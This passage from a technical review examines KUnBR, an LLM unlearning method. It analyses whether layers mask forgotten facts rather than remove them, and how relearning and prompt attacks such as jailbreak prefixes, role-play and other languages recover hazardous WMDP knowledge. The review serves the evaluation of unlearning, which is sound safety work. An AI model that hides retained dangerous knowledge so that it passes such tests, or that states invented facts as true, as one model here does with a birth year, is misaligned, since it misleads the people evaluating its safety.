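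Transformer layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which makes hiding harder. With $h = w_1 x$, a later layer that adds $w_2 h$ gives

$$z = h + w_2 h = (1 + w_2)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = 1 + w_2 .$$

The 1 comes from the direct path around the layer. If the layer stops contributing, $w_2$ is 0 and the gradient passes through in full. Cutting the derivative to 0.05 requires $w_2 = -0.95$, which means the layer subtracts 95% of what the direct path carries. A cover layer can therefore block the direct path too, but only by cancelling its signal.

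He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the same split between a direct path and a path through the layers, for image classifiers. They considered complete cancellation unlikely, because the layers' term would have to equal −1 for every example in a batch. That argument is weaker for unlearning, where a cover only has to cancel the part of the hidden state that carries the forget-set facts. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 that carries them, a layer with the Jacobian

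$$J = I - 0.95\,uu^{\top}$$

shrinks the gradient along $u$ twentyfold and leaves every direction at right angles to it unchanged. Every forget-set example in a batch could lose most of its signal this way while retain-set text passed through normally.

The blocking can also be spread over many layers. Block 2 has 24 layers after it, and if each of them weakened the signal by 12%, about 5% would remain. Such losses can compound badly. When He and colleagues halved the direct path in each of the 54 residual units of a 110-layer classifier, it failed to train properly. When they also halved the layers' own contributions, it trained, but its test error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network. A twentyfold cut is mild by comparison, and their changes also weakened the forward signal, but the experiment shows that a blocked path can seriously hamper training.

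### When hiding a fact makes its gradient larger

Both examples held the output error fixed. In practice, hiding an answer lowers its probability $p$, and gradient ascent pushes harder on improbable answers. Suppose the original model gives an answer with probability 0.99. Unlearning then cuts the later layer's derivative from 1 to 0.05 and brings the probability down to 0.05. The output error times the derivative changes as follows:

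$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475 .$$

The later layer weakens the gradient twentyfold, but the output error has grown 95-fold, so the gradient that reaches the hidden fact is now nearly five times as large as before unlearning.

Shrinking the signal would not by itself bring the probability down to 0.05. With four options and the other three logits at zero, dividing the right answer's logit by 20 leaves its probability at about 0.31, and the gradient still rises, to 0.035. To reduce the probability further, the layer also has to lower the logit in another way, for example by subtracting a fixed amount. A layer that only subtracted a fixed amount would leave the derivative at 1. The gradient at a probability of 0.05 would be 0.95, so this type of cover would not obstruct it.

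This explanation works better for facts the model knew less well. If a fact's original probability was 0.60, its gradient starts at 0.40 and falls more than eightfold to 0.0475. If the original probability was about 0.95, the gradient is roughly unchanged. Obstruction is therefore least likely for the facts the model knew best, unless the cover weakens the signal much more than twentyfold.

Grafting restores the later layer's derivative, but it also brings back the answer and so shrinks the output error. The table follows the gradient at the output of the block that stores the fact, assuming that pre-unlearning did not change the block. It leaves out the retain term and includes negative preference optimization (NPO) with $\beta = 1$:

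| | Original model | Unlearned model | Grafted model, first step | Grafted model, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Derivative of the later layer | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Under gradient ascent, the block starts with a smaller gradient in the grafted model than it had in the unlearned one. Its gradient becomes the larger of the two once re-training has pushed the answer's probability below about 0.95. It can then grow towards 1, whereas in the unlearned model it can't exceed 0.05 while the cover stays in place. Grafting could therefore help as re-training proceeds, but not from the first step.

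NPO fits the idea of obstruction better. Its weight depends on the answer's probability, not on whether the model still contains the fact, so a hidden fact gets the same weight as a forgotten one. At a probability of 0.05, the weight has dropped to about 0.10, which leaves the hidden fact with less than half of its original gradient. Grafting restores the answer and the full weight. However, KUnBR trains with gradient difference, which has no such weight.

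The size of the gradient may also matter less than it appears from these figures, because many optimisers rescale it. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW, a standard choice, is scale-invariant, so multiplying every gradient by the same number hardly changes its steps. Lion, which Deeb and Roger use for the relearning test, takes only the sign of a running average of each weight's gradient. Guo and colleagues do not name their optimiser, though their learning rate for KUnBR, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, is within the range that Deeb and Roger tried with Lion. With either optimiser, a cover would do little to slow training if it weakened all gradients equally, but it would still matter if it weakened the forget gradient more than the retain gradient, because the retain term would then have more influence on each step.

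### Gradients measured during unlearning

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how gradients change during unlearning. It defines the G-effect as the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the ordinary loss. Under gradient ascent, these two gradients point in exactly opposite directions on the forget set. The G-effect there is then minus the squared length of the gradient, up to a constant, so it shows how much signal each group of layers receives.

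In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained with gradient ascent for about 60 steps to forget 5% of TOFU's invented authors. The G-effect fell from around zero to about −350,000. It was much stronger in the first 11 layers than in the middle or last 11, so the layers furthest from the output received the most signal. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cover near the output blocks the gradient.

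By the end of the run, however, the overall G-effect had returned towards zero but stayed large in the matrix that produces the logits. The output error was presumably still large, but little of it reached the layers below. This resembles obstruction, but by then gradient ascent had badly damaged the model, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40. Pre-unlearning includes a retain loss, so it shouldn't damage a model that badly.

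Wang and colleagues attribute the surge to a factor of $1/p$, which grows without limit as the answer becomes less likely. They write the gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$. This is compatible with a bounded output error because, for a one-token answer, $\nabla p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$. The $p$'s cancel, leaving the output error $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. Increasing the output error from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the squared gradient by 10,000, which could account for most of the surge without any change in the Jacobians.

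The NPO weight fell rapidly from 1 towards 0, and the G-effect was much weaker than under gradient ascent. The early layers again had the strongest signal. None of these runs included a grafted model, and the models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, so the results are only indirectly relevant to KUnBR.

### What happens without re-insertion or pre-unlearning

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Guo and colleagues ran two on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives forget accuracy after unlearning and then after the relearning test, in per cent:

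| Dataset | Original model, before unlearning | Full KUnBR | Without re-insertion | Without pre-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 36.9 → 43.9 | 64.9 → 80.2 | 46.4 → 54.1 |
| WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 29.2 → 38.8 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 29.9 → 56.6 |
| Years | 63.2 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 25.9 → 36.7 |
| MMLU | 54.7 | 16.5 → 28.0 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 36.3 → 40.7 |

Without re-insertion, accuracy after relearning is 24 to 36 points higher than with the full method, far outside the margin of about 11 points for two single runs. WMDP-Deduped and Years give the fairest comparison, because forget accuracy before relearning was nearly the same with and without re-insertion. On Random Birthdays and MMLU, forget accuracy before relearning was much higher without re-insertion, so the higher accuracy after relearning partly reflects weaker initial unlearning.

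Removing pre-unlearning has a smaller and less consistent effect. It raises accuracy after relearning by 17.8 points on WMDP-Deduped, 12.7 on MMLU and 10.2 on Random Birthdays, but by only 0.7 on Years, which is about one question. Guo and colleagues state that the full method scores lower on every metric, but forget accuracy on Years is 25.9% with or without pre-unlearning. They attribute the benefit of pre-unlearning to faster convergence. If each block was trained for the same number of steps in both versions, the version without pre-unlearning also had less training overall, which could explain some of the gap.

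This version also tests the obstruction account. Without pre-unlearning there is no unlearned model, so KUnBR takes each block from the original model and puts it back in the same place. Grafting therefore changes no weights, and no cover layer exists yet. This version still achieves 98% of the full method's improvement over the version without re-insertion on Years, 72% on Random Birthdays and 57% on MMLU. On those datasets, most of the benefit doesn't depend on getting around an existing cover layer. It seems to come from training the blocks separately, each among frozen original layers, and then combining them.

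That still fits another part of Guo and colleagues' explanation, that frozen original layers cannot turn into new covers during re-training. KUnBR's low score on Years also doesn't seem to depend on a cover in the last block, since the version without pre-unlearning ends with the original last block and does almost as well.

The exception is WMDP-Deduped, the dataset closest to the task of removing dangerous knowledge. Re-insertion without pre-unlearning lowered accuracy after relearning only from 62.4% to 56.6%, which is within the margin of error. Only combining the two steps made a clear difference. This result would be expected if re-insertion bypasses masking that pre-unlearning created, but two rounds of forgetting may also be more effective than one.

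### The re-trained block as a cover

Freezing the other layers stops them from learning to hide knowledge without removing it, but the re-trained block can still do so. While KUnBR re-trains block 2, the other seven blocks of the grafted model keep whatever information they held about the forget set. Block 2 can raise the forget loss by losing its own information or by suppressing what the other blocks contribute. Deeb and Roger deliberately hid facts in a similar way when they trained the upper half of a model to forget birthdays that the frozen lower half still held.

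If each re-trained block learns to suppress the facts, the finished model has six blocks that each partly hide them. The relearning test might then undo too little of this suppression, and the score would stay low even though much of the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger's warning that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different layers is therefore especially relevant to KUnBR.

Guo and colleagues address the related concern that shallow forgetting has merely moved inside the blocks. They treat a block as a unit of memory, not as a small language model in which one part could suppress what another part stores, and they argue that good results with single-layer blocks confirm real removal. But a single layer can suppress what other layers contribute, just as a block of four can. The results with single-layer blocks also varied widely. When Guo and colleagues re-trained half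 of the layers one at a time, accuracy on Years after relearning was 50.0%.

### The retain coefficient

All eight accuracies for the version without re-insertion match those of the gradient difference baseline in the main comparison. Guo and colleagues explain that KUnBR reduces to gradient difference without re-insertion, so they probably reused the baseline's results. But they list a retain coefficient $\alpha$ of 1 for that baseline and 0.1 for KUnBR, so the ablation appears to change the coefficient as well as remove re-insertion.

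The difference could be large, because each step raises the forget loss in proportion to $\lVert g_f \rVert^2 - \alpha\, g_f \cdot g_r$, where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the forget and retain gradients. Suppose these gradients are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The forget loss then rises at 50% of the rate it would have without the retain term if $\alpha = 1$, and at 95% if $\alpha = 0.1$. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the rates are 10% and 91%. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of the retain loss, which may cause the model to relearn what the forget loss is meant to remove when the two gradients oppose each other.

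A lower retain coefficient can also make up for obstruction. If the hidden fact's gradient is 0.0475 and the opposing retain gradient on the same weight is 0.04, the net push towards forgetting is 0.0075 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.0435 with a coefficient of 0.1. The push is almost six times as strong with the lower coefficient, even though the cover is still in place.

Other results suggest that the coefficient isn't the main cause of KUnBR's advantage. Plain gradient ascent has no retain term, so its coefficient is effectively 0. In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, its accuracy after relearning was 87.2% on Random Birthdays, 66.8% on WMDP-Deduped, 50.6% on Years and 59.2% on MMLU. It scored lower than gradient difference only on Years, where the 17.7-point gap was a little over half of KUnBR's improvement. If a coefficient of 0.1 gives results between those for 0 and 1, it explains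 part of the gain on Years and almost none elsewhere. Deeb and Roger also often recovered facts from models trained without a retain loss.

This inference is indirect. The gradient ascent runs used a higher learning rate than the gradient difference runs, and their settings include an unexplained retain coefficient of 1, so they may have included a retain term. A small retain coefficient could also work better than either extreme, as Zhang and colleagues found for a moderate retain weight with NPO.

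### Controls for the effect of grafting

Even with equal coefficients, the ablation would compare training all layers together with training six blocks separately in grafted models. It lacks a control that re-trains the same six blocks one at a time inside the unlearned model, with everything else frozen and the same number of steps. If this control worked as well as KUnBR, the benefit would come from training the blocks separately, and moving them into the original model would be unnecessary. If it worked much worse, that would be good evidence that the surrounding unlearned layers interfere with re-training.

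Measuring the gradients would take even less compute, because Guo and colleagues already compute forget-set gradients for every layer to get the knowledge densities. Comparing these gradients for each block in the unlearned and grafted models, before the first re-training step, would show whether grafting makes them larger. Dividing the gradient at the block's output by the output error would separate the effect of the later layers from the effect of changes in the model's confidence.

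The surge in density in the last two layers may be a hint of a cover just below them, since a cover there would make the gradient large above it and small beneath it. But the surge would point to a cover only if it was absent before pre-unlearning, and Guo and colleagues don't report whether it was.

Xiao and colleagues have a good way to compare the resulting scores. They train two versions of a method up to the same loss limit on Wikipedia text, save a copy of each after every epoch, and run the relearning test on every copy. They then compare copies with nearly equal forget accuracy, so that neither version can look more robust merely because it forgot less or damaged the rest of the model more.

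## How much deeper the forgetting goes

Guo and colleagues compared KUnBR with five baselines on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta. Each cell below gives forget accuracy (%) after unlearning and then after the relearning test. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model and method | WMDP-Deduped | MMLU | Years | Random Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama**, original | 65.6 | 54.7 | 63.2 | 99.3 |
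| Gradient ascent | 29.2 → 66.8 | 24.2 → 59.2 | 25.9 → 50.6 | 23.5 → 87.2 |
| Gradient difference | 30.5 → 62.4 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.8 → 49.0 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 36.3 → 88.5 |
| Random incorrect answers | 26.2 → 52.2 | 26.7 → 48.4 | 18.3 → 65.8 | 61.7 → 73.8 |
| NPO | 35.6 → 58.4 | 31.2 → 38.8 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 → 38.8 | 16.5 → 28.0 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
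| **Zephyr**, original | 59.2 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 96.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 35.0 → 57.3 | 24.2 → 47.1 | 25.3 → 56.3 | Not given |
| Gradient difference | 26.8 → 52.2 | 34.4 → 48.4 | 26.0 → 58.9 | 32.5 → 46.5 |
| RMU | 24.8 → 56.7 | 47.8 → 54.8 | 20.9 → 59.5 | 46.5 → 54.1 |
| Random incorrect answers | 19.1 → 47.8 | 35.7 → 47.8 | 24.1 → 58.9 | 35.7 → 47.5 |
| NPO | 41.4 → 49.7 | 31.2 → 42.0 | 24.1 → 56.3 | 47.1 → 55.4 |
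| KUnBR | 23.6 → 42.7 | 19.1 → 34.4 | 25.3 → 28.5 | 26.8 → 47.1 |

KUnBR has the lowest accuracy after the relearning test in seven of the eight comparisons, but some knowledge still comes back. With about 157 questions, a model that only guesses should score between 18% and 32% in 95% of runs. KUnBR scores above that range in six of the eight comparisons, and its results are consistent with guessing only for MMLU with Llama and Years with Zephyr.

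On Years, the original Llama model scores 38 points above the 25% expected from guessing. After relearning, the KUnBR model scores 11 points above it, or 29% of the original model's lead over guessing. Across the four datasets, the KUnBR models end with 10% to 34% of the original lead on Llama and 11% to 52% on Zephyr. The lowest-scoring baseline in each case ends with 46% to 67% on Llama and 30% to 100% on Zephyr.

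### Claims that don't match the scores

Guo and colleagues report that KUnBR has the smallest rise in accuracy on all four datasets with Llama. But on MMLU, accuracy rises by 11.5 points for KUnBR and 7.6 for NPO, and on Random Birthdays it rises by 7.0 points for both.

The MMLU exception is less damaging than it looks. KUnBR starts at 16.5%, so 8.5 of the 11.5 points it gains only bring it up to the level of guessing. NPO starts above that level and ends 10.8 points higher than KUnBR. The NPO model had also lost most of its general capability and scored zero on factual recall.

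The other claim is that KUnBR has the best accuracy after relearning with Zephyr. On Random Birthdays, gradient difference ends at 46.5% and KUnBR at 47.1%, a difference of one question. KUnBR's accuracy there rises by about 20 points, the most of any method tested.

Several pairs in the table start from nearly equal forget accuracy, which allows the kind of matched comparison that Xiao and colleagues make:

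| Model and dataset | Baseline | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Random Birthdays | RMU, 36.3 → 88.5 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
| Llama, WMDP-Deduped | Gradient ascent, 29.2 → 66.8 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Llama, Years | Gradient ascent, 25.9 → 50.6 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| Zephyr, WMDP-Deduped | RMU, 24.8 → 56.7 | 23.6 → 42.7 |
| Zephyr, Years | Gradient ascent, 25.3 → 56.3 | 25.3 → 28.5 |

KUnBR ends at least 14 points lower in every pair. This is the best evidence for it, because a weaker start can't explain the difference.

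### Which gaps are secure

The 95% margin for the difference between two single runs is about 11 points. The next table compares KUnBR with whichever baseline did best after the relearning test:

| Model and dataset | Lowest baseline | KUnBR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Random Birthdays | 73.8 | 43.9 | 29.9 |
| Zephyr, Years | 56.3 | 28.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama, Years | 50.6 | 36.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama, WMDP-Deduped | 52.2 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
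| Llama, MMLU | 38.8 | 28.0 | 10.8 |
| Zephyr, MMLU | 42.0 | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| Zephyr, WMDP-Deduped | 47.8 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| Zephyr, Random Birthdays | 46.5 | 47.1 | −0.6 |

The first four gaps exceed the margin, and the fifth is borderline. The last three could easily come from the choice of questions. The average gap is 13.6 points. Even if the two models' results on the same dataset are counted as one independent comparison, the margin for that average is under 6 points, so sampling error doesn't explain KUnBR's overall advantage. Using the lowest of several baselines also slightly favours the baselines, because the lowest score can be partly luck.

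These margins leave out random variation in training. They also treat the questions as a random sample, which is doubtful for MMLU. Deeb and Roger split that dataset by groups of subjects, so a single run tests recall in only one group.

The largest gap, on Random Birthdays with Llama, depends on weak baselines. Models trained with gradient difference or random incorrect answers still scored above 60% after unlearning, so they had forgotten little. When Deeb and Roger applied the same two methods to this dataset, the recovery rates were below 35%, so accuracy after relearning must also have been below 35%, which is lower than KUnBR's 43.9%.

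The two sets of experiments aren't identical, and Guo and colleagues do not say whether they used the corrected dataset or the earlier version with duplicate names, from which the test did recover information. Still, well-tuned gradient difference may do as well as KUnBR on fine-tuned facts. On the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, Deeb and Roger also found that the test recovered nearly everything after gradient difference, so the comparison there is more reliable.

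### Scores below chance

After unlearning, the Llama model answers only 16.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, or about 26 of 157. Guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time. The table has about thirty forget accuracies near or below chance, so one such result could be luck, but there are two other explanations.

One possible explanation for the 16.5% score is that the model always picks the same letter. Its score would then be the share of questions for which that letter is right, which would have to be unusually low. The Years results suggest that this kind of collapse does happen. With Llama, gradient ascent, gradient difference, KUnBR and KUnBR without pre-unlearning all score exactly 25.9%, or 41 of 158. Their scores would have to match if all four models always chose the same letter, and independent guessing would very rarely produce such a match. If this is what happened,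 forget accuracy shows that the models stopped answering the questions but doesn't measure what they still know.

The other explanation is that the model recognises the right answer and avoids it. Anyone who knows this can use it. By ruling out the model's choice and guessing among the other three options, an attacker would be right

$$\frac{1 - 0.165}{3} \approx 27.8\%$$

of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. If the model never chose the right answer, the same trick would work 33% of the time. It would work far better if the model reliably ranked the right answer last, because the attacker could then pick the least likely option and be right every time. A score of 16.5% is compatible with anything from a trace of information to nearly complete knowledge in reverse, depending on where the right answer ranks when it isn't first.

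In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) check this by looking at where the right answer ranks among the options. They worked with models that handle both images and text, and they count it as a failure if unlearning pushes the right answer to the bottom. After their method, an 8-billion-parameter model that wasn't allowed to refuse chose the right answer 15.8% of the time, close to KUnBR's 16.5%. The right answer came second in 30.0% of cases, third in 30.0% and last in 24.2%.

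The best attack that always picked the same rank was therefore right 30.0% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Ruling out the model's first choice gave 28.1%. They also rotated the options so that each answer appeared once under every letter, to check that a preference for certain letters did not explain the result. Guo and colleagues report only whether the first choice was right, so their MMLU score can't be interpreted this way.

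Changing the order of the answer options can also reveal knowledge that testing in a single order misses. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes image-and-text models that had learned science questions with the options in four different orders. After unlearning on the original order, the models still answered 25% of the questions they got wrong in that order correctly in every rotated and reversed order, compared with 6% for a model retrained without them.

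A low score after unlearning does not show that the forgetting is deep. The random incorrect answers method has the lowest forget accuracy on Years with Llama, at 18.3%, but its accuracy rises to 65.8% after relearning, slightly above the original model's. KUnBR's MMLU score is more encouraging because it stays near chance after relearning, at 28.0%.

### The number and size of the blocks

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of blocks, $M$, and the share of them that KUnBR re-trains, on the Years dataset. They do not name the model. Within each column below, KUnBR re-trains the same number of layers (8, 16 or 24 of 32), while the number of blocks changes from row to row. By default, $M = 8$ and KUnBR re-trains 75% of the blocks.

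| Number of blocks, $M$ | 25% re-trained | 50% re-trained | 75% re-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1 → 25.9 | 23.4 → 45.6 | 23.4 → 25.9 |
| 8 | 23.4 → 44.9 | 20.9 → 30.4 | 24.1 → 31.6 |
| 16 | 25.0 → 24.7 | 30.4 → 50.0 | 38.6 → 15.2 |
| 32 | 25.0 → 23.4 | 34.8 → 50.0 | 53.8 → 29.1 |

They conclude that KUnBR is robust to these settings because most of them beat the baselines. All twelve settings do end below the best Llama baseline on Years (gradient ascent, at 50.6%), but two of them by only one question. Accuracy after relearning ranges from 15.2% to 50.0%, with no steady trend. With four blocks, re-training a second block raises it from 25.9% to 45.6% and re-training a third brings it back to 25.9%, changes too large to come from sampling error alone.

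Two of the three settings with four blocks end at chance level, lower than any setting with eight. This doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' explanation either, which is that large blocks make it hard to isolate knowledge and so weaken resistance to relearning. Seven of the twelve settings do better than the default, which at least suggests that Guo and colleagues did not choose the default to get the best score on this test.

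The default setting also gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. It ends at 31.6% here, but in the main comparison it ends at 36.0% with Llama and 28.5% with Zephyr. If the model here is Llama, the same settings produced results seven questions apart.

The strangest result is at $M = 32$ with 75% re-trained. The model gets 53.8% of the questions right after unlearning, so it has forgotten little. Then it trains on the correct answers to four-fifths of the facts, and its accuracy on the rest falls to 29.1%. Guo and colleagues mark this as a case in which the attack recalled no knowledge. But the model still had the knowledge before the attack, and an attacker could have got it just by asking. The low final score shows that the relearning test damaged the model's answers, perhaps because the training was unstable. The setting with 16 blocks and 75% re-trained has the same problem, with accuracy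 falling from 38.6% to 15.2%.

Taking the higher of the two accuracies as the attacker's result avoids this mistake. In the 75% column, the higher accuracies are 25.9%, 31.6%, 38.6% and 53.8%, so finer blocks do steadily worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that very small blocks ignore dependencies between layers. Another possible cause is that each block gets less training when there are more blocks, but the paper doesn't report the number of steps.

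The two falls also raise a question about how Guo and colleagues ran the test. Deeb and Roger report the best result across several learning rates and passes through the training facts. Their lowest learning rate should change the model only slightly, so the best result should rarely be far below the starting accuracy. A fall of 25 points suggests that Guo and colleagues tried fewer settings or reported the accuracy at the end of training. If so, their scores, including those in the main comparison, may understate what a determined attacker could recover. Their test brought several baselines back to the original accuracy or above, but the best learning rate for a KUnBR model may be different.

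### The prompt-based test

Retraining requires access to the weights. Most people who use a model can only change the prompt, and Guo and colleagues describe a test of this kind in the arXiv version of their paper. They list nine types of attack on WMDP questions:

- adding a prefix designed to get past the unlearning
- adding a suffix that begins an affirmative answer
- asking the model to play a role
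- presenting the question as multiple choice
- reversing the question
- replacing words with synonyms
- adding background hints
- giving examples in the prompt
- asking in another language

The paper gives figures for only one attack, apparently the added prefix. The attack raised accuracy from 18.18% to 21.21% in the model unlearned with gradient difference, but accuracy stayed at 18.18% in the model unlearned with KUnBR. These percentages correspond to 6 and 7 correct answers out of 33, so the difference may be a single question. With 33 questions, the margin of error for each score is about 13 points.

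The attack was also too weak to distinguish between the methods. After gradient difference, the relearning test raised Llama's accuracy on WMDP-Deduped from 30.5% to 62.4%, so the knowledge was still there, but the prefix recovered at most a few points. A model could therefore resist the attack and still retain just as much knowledge. The conference version leaves out this test.

Both versions include sample answers about Julia Brown, a fictional person whose birth year, 1989, the models were supposed to forget. The KUnBR model gives 1960 after unlearning and 1986 after relearning, each time in a fluent sentence. Guo and colleagues say the gradient difference model answers incorrectly after unlearning, but the answer they print is 1989, the correct year. One question can't show which method forgets more deeply, but both times the KUnBR model states a made-up year as fact instead of responding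 "I don't know."

### Could the blocks be hiding knowledge separately?

The strongest objection to KUnBR's results is based on Deeb and Roger's warning that their test may miss facts hidden in separate layers. Retraining on some facts would undo the hiding only in the layers where those facts are hidden. KUnBR trains its blocks separately, so it could hide knowledge in this way.

KUnBR, however, trains every block on the whole forget set rather than assigning different facts to different blocks. The warning would apply exactly only if each block specialised, for example by suppressing mainly the facts that the original model retrieves at that block's depth. This could happen, because the depth at which an answer forms varies from fact to fact.

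Even without specialisation, several covers in a row could defeat the test while leaving the fact intact. Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 higher than those of the other three options, which gives it a probability of 95%. Suppose also that each cover multiplies this lead by 0.1, and that relearning weakens each cover until it multiplies the lead by 0.7 instead.

| Probability of the right answer | One cover | Six covers |
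|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 33% | 25% |
| After relearning | 85% | 35% |

The same amount of relearning nearly restores an answer behind one cover but leaves an answer behind six close to chance, because $0.7^6$ is only about 0.12. Other influences on the model's choice could easily outweigh a lead that small.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a model to have several suppressing mechanisms, which they call inhibitors. They divided the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. They made the model forget A while it retained B and C, then forget A and B while it retained C, and finally forget all three. They hypothesized that each stage adds an inhibitor. The last inhibitor covers all three parts, but the two earlier ones also suppress A. Retraining on C should therefore remove only the last inhibitor and leave A suppressed.

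They tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta with WMDP questions, using RMU for each stage. They retrained the models on one part in two ways, with multiple-choice questions, as in the usual relearning test, and with raw text on the subject. The table gives accuracy on part A:

| Method and part used for retraining | Multiple-choice questions | Raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RMU, part B | 41% | 48% |
| Layered RMU, part B | 31% | 44% |
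| Ordinary RMU, part C | 43% | 50% |
| Layered RMU, part C | 26% | 36% |

After retraining on questions from part C, the layered model scored 26% on part A, which is about chance level and looks like complete removal. Retraining on raw text about C raised the score to 36%, so the usual test had probably missed some hidden knowledge. Some of the increase could be new learning if the texts also covered facts in A. With RMU, the barrier also worked in only one direction, since retraining on A restored B and C about as easily as in the ordinary model. This is expected if A lies behind all three inhibitors and retraining on it removes them all.

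This shows that a method can lower relearning scores through how it arranges its suppression, without removing all the knowledge, but it doesn't show that KUnBR does so. Qian and colleagues separated their inhibitors by fact, while KUnBR separates its training by layer, so retraining a KUnBR model on any of the forgotten facts should act on all six blocks at once.

Guo and colleagues reply to a similar concern only in the arXiv version of their paper, where they report that KUnBR resists relearning when each block is a single layer. That reply addresses hiding within a block, but not the hiding across the model that Deeb and Roger warn about. Smaller blocks would, if anything, spread the hiding more widely.

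The single-layer results are also weak support, since only the setting that re-trains 8 layers forgets well and stays at chance after relearning.

The same experiments support a better reply, which Guo and colleagues don't make. If KUnBR owed its low scores to a series of covers, re-training more blocks should make relearning harder. Instead, one of the best results comes from re-training a single block of eight layers, which ends at 25.9%, while re-training 16 single-layer blocks ends at 50.0%. One re-trained block can't form a series of six covers, though it could still work together with whatever pre-unlearning hid in the rest of the model. The evidence is also limited to one dataset, probably with one run per setting.

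Qian and colleagues retrained their models on raw text, and doing the same with KUnBR models would test the objection directly. So would trying a wider range of learning rates, since stronger training might get through several covers where gentle training fails. Nobody appears to have published either experiment, or an independent replication of KUnBR, in the nine months since Guo and colleagues' paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

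## What happens to general capability

Guo and colleagues ran four tests to check whether unlearning had damaged the models' ability to reason or write. The tests come from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which the task is to forget famous people.

### The four tests

Big-Bench-Hard tests reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it as 6,511 questions across 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. The tasks include sorting words and working out whether a logical expression is true. In RWKU's version, the prompt gives three worked examples, and the model reasons step by step and has to end with "so the answer is" followed by its answer. Only an exact match counts, so a model that reasons correctly but doesn't follow the format gets no credit.

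Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, list several weaknesses. Some tasks have shortcuts. In one about shapes, for example, three line-drawing commands always mean a triangle. The questions average only about 700 characters and usually need few steps, so the test could miss damage to longer reasoning. Eight tasks have two possible answers and another five have at most five, which means that guessing in the right format would score at least

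$$\frac{8 \times 50\% + 5 \times 20\%}{23} \approx 22\% .$$

TriviaQA tests factual recall. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, along with documents containing the answers. RWKU leaves out the documents, so the model has to answer from memory. The F1 score measures how closely the words match. If the model's answer has $a$ words, the reference has $r$ and they share $c$, then

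$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a + r} .$$

A model asked who directed *The Shining* scores 100% for "Stanley Kubrick" but 50% for "It was directed by Stanley Kubrick". It can therefore raise its score by giving shorter answers, even if it has learned nothing new. This may explain why Llama 3's TriviaQA score rose from 53.5 to 59.3 in RWKU after it was trained to say it didn't know the answers to questions about a famous person.

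TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn misconceptions from their training text. A model could therefore lose knowledge without scoring lower. RWKU uses a multiple-choice version that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

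A model can work out the answers to some of these questions from the options alone. If two options mean the same thing, for example, neither can be the only correct one. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, addresses this with a version that pairs one right answer with one similar-looking wrong answer. Neither version tests whether a model invents facts about the forgotten subject, as the KUnBR model did when asked for Julia Brown's birth year.

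The fluency test has the model respond to general instructions and measures how varied its wording is. For sequences of $n$ words, the entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_w f_n(w) \log_2 f_n(w),$$

where $f_n(w)$ is the share of the text's sequences that are $w$. The score is a weighted average for pairs and triples of words, with triples counting twice as much in the formula that *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives. The published figures appear to be 100 times the entropy. On that scale, a score of 706 corresponds to about 133 different sequences, all equally common.

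Heavy repetition lowers the fluency score, but nonsense doesn't necessarily lower it. *See the Unseen* (2024) argues that the score rewards diverse words and doesn't measure fluency in the ordinary sense. *In-Context Editing* (2024) makes a similar criticism and recommends also measuring perplexity with another language model. In RWKU, training Llama 3 to prefer made-up facts about a person raised its fluency score from 705.8 to 725.9, while its TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 25.8.

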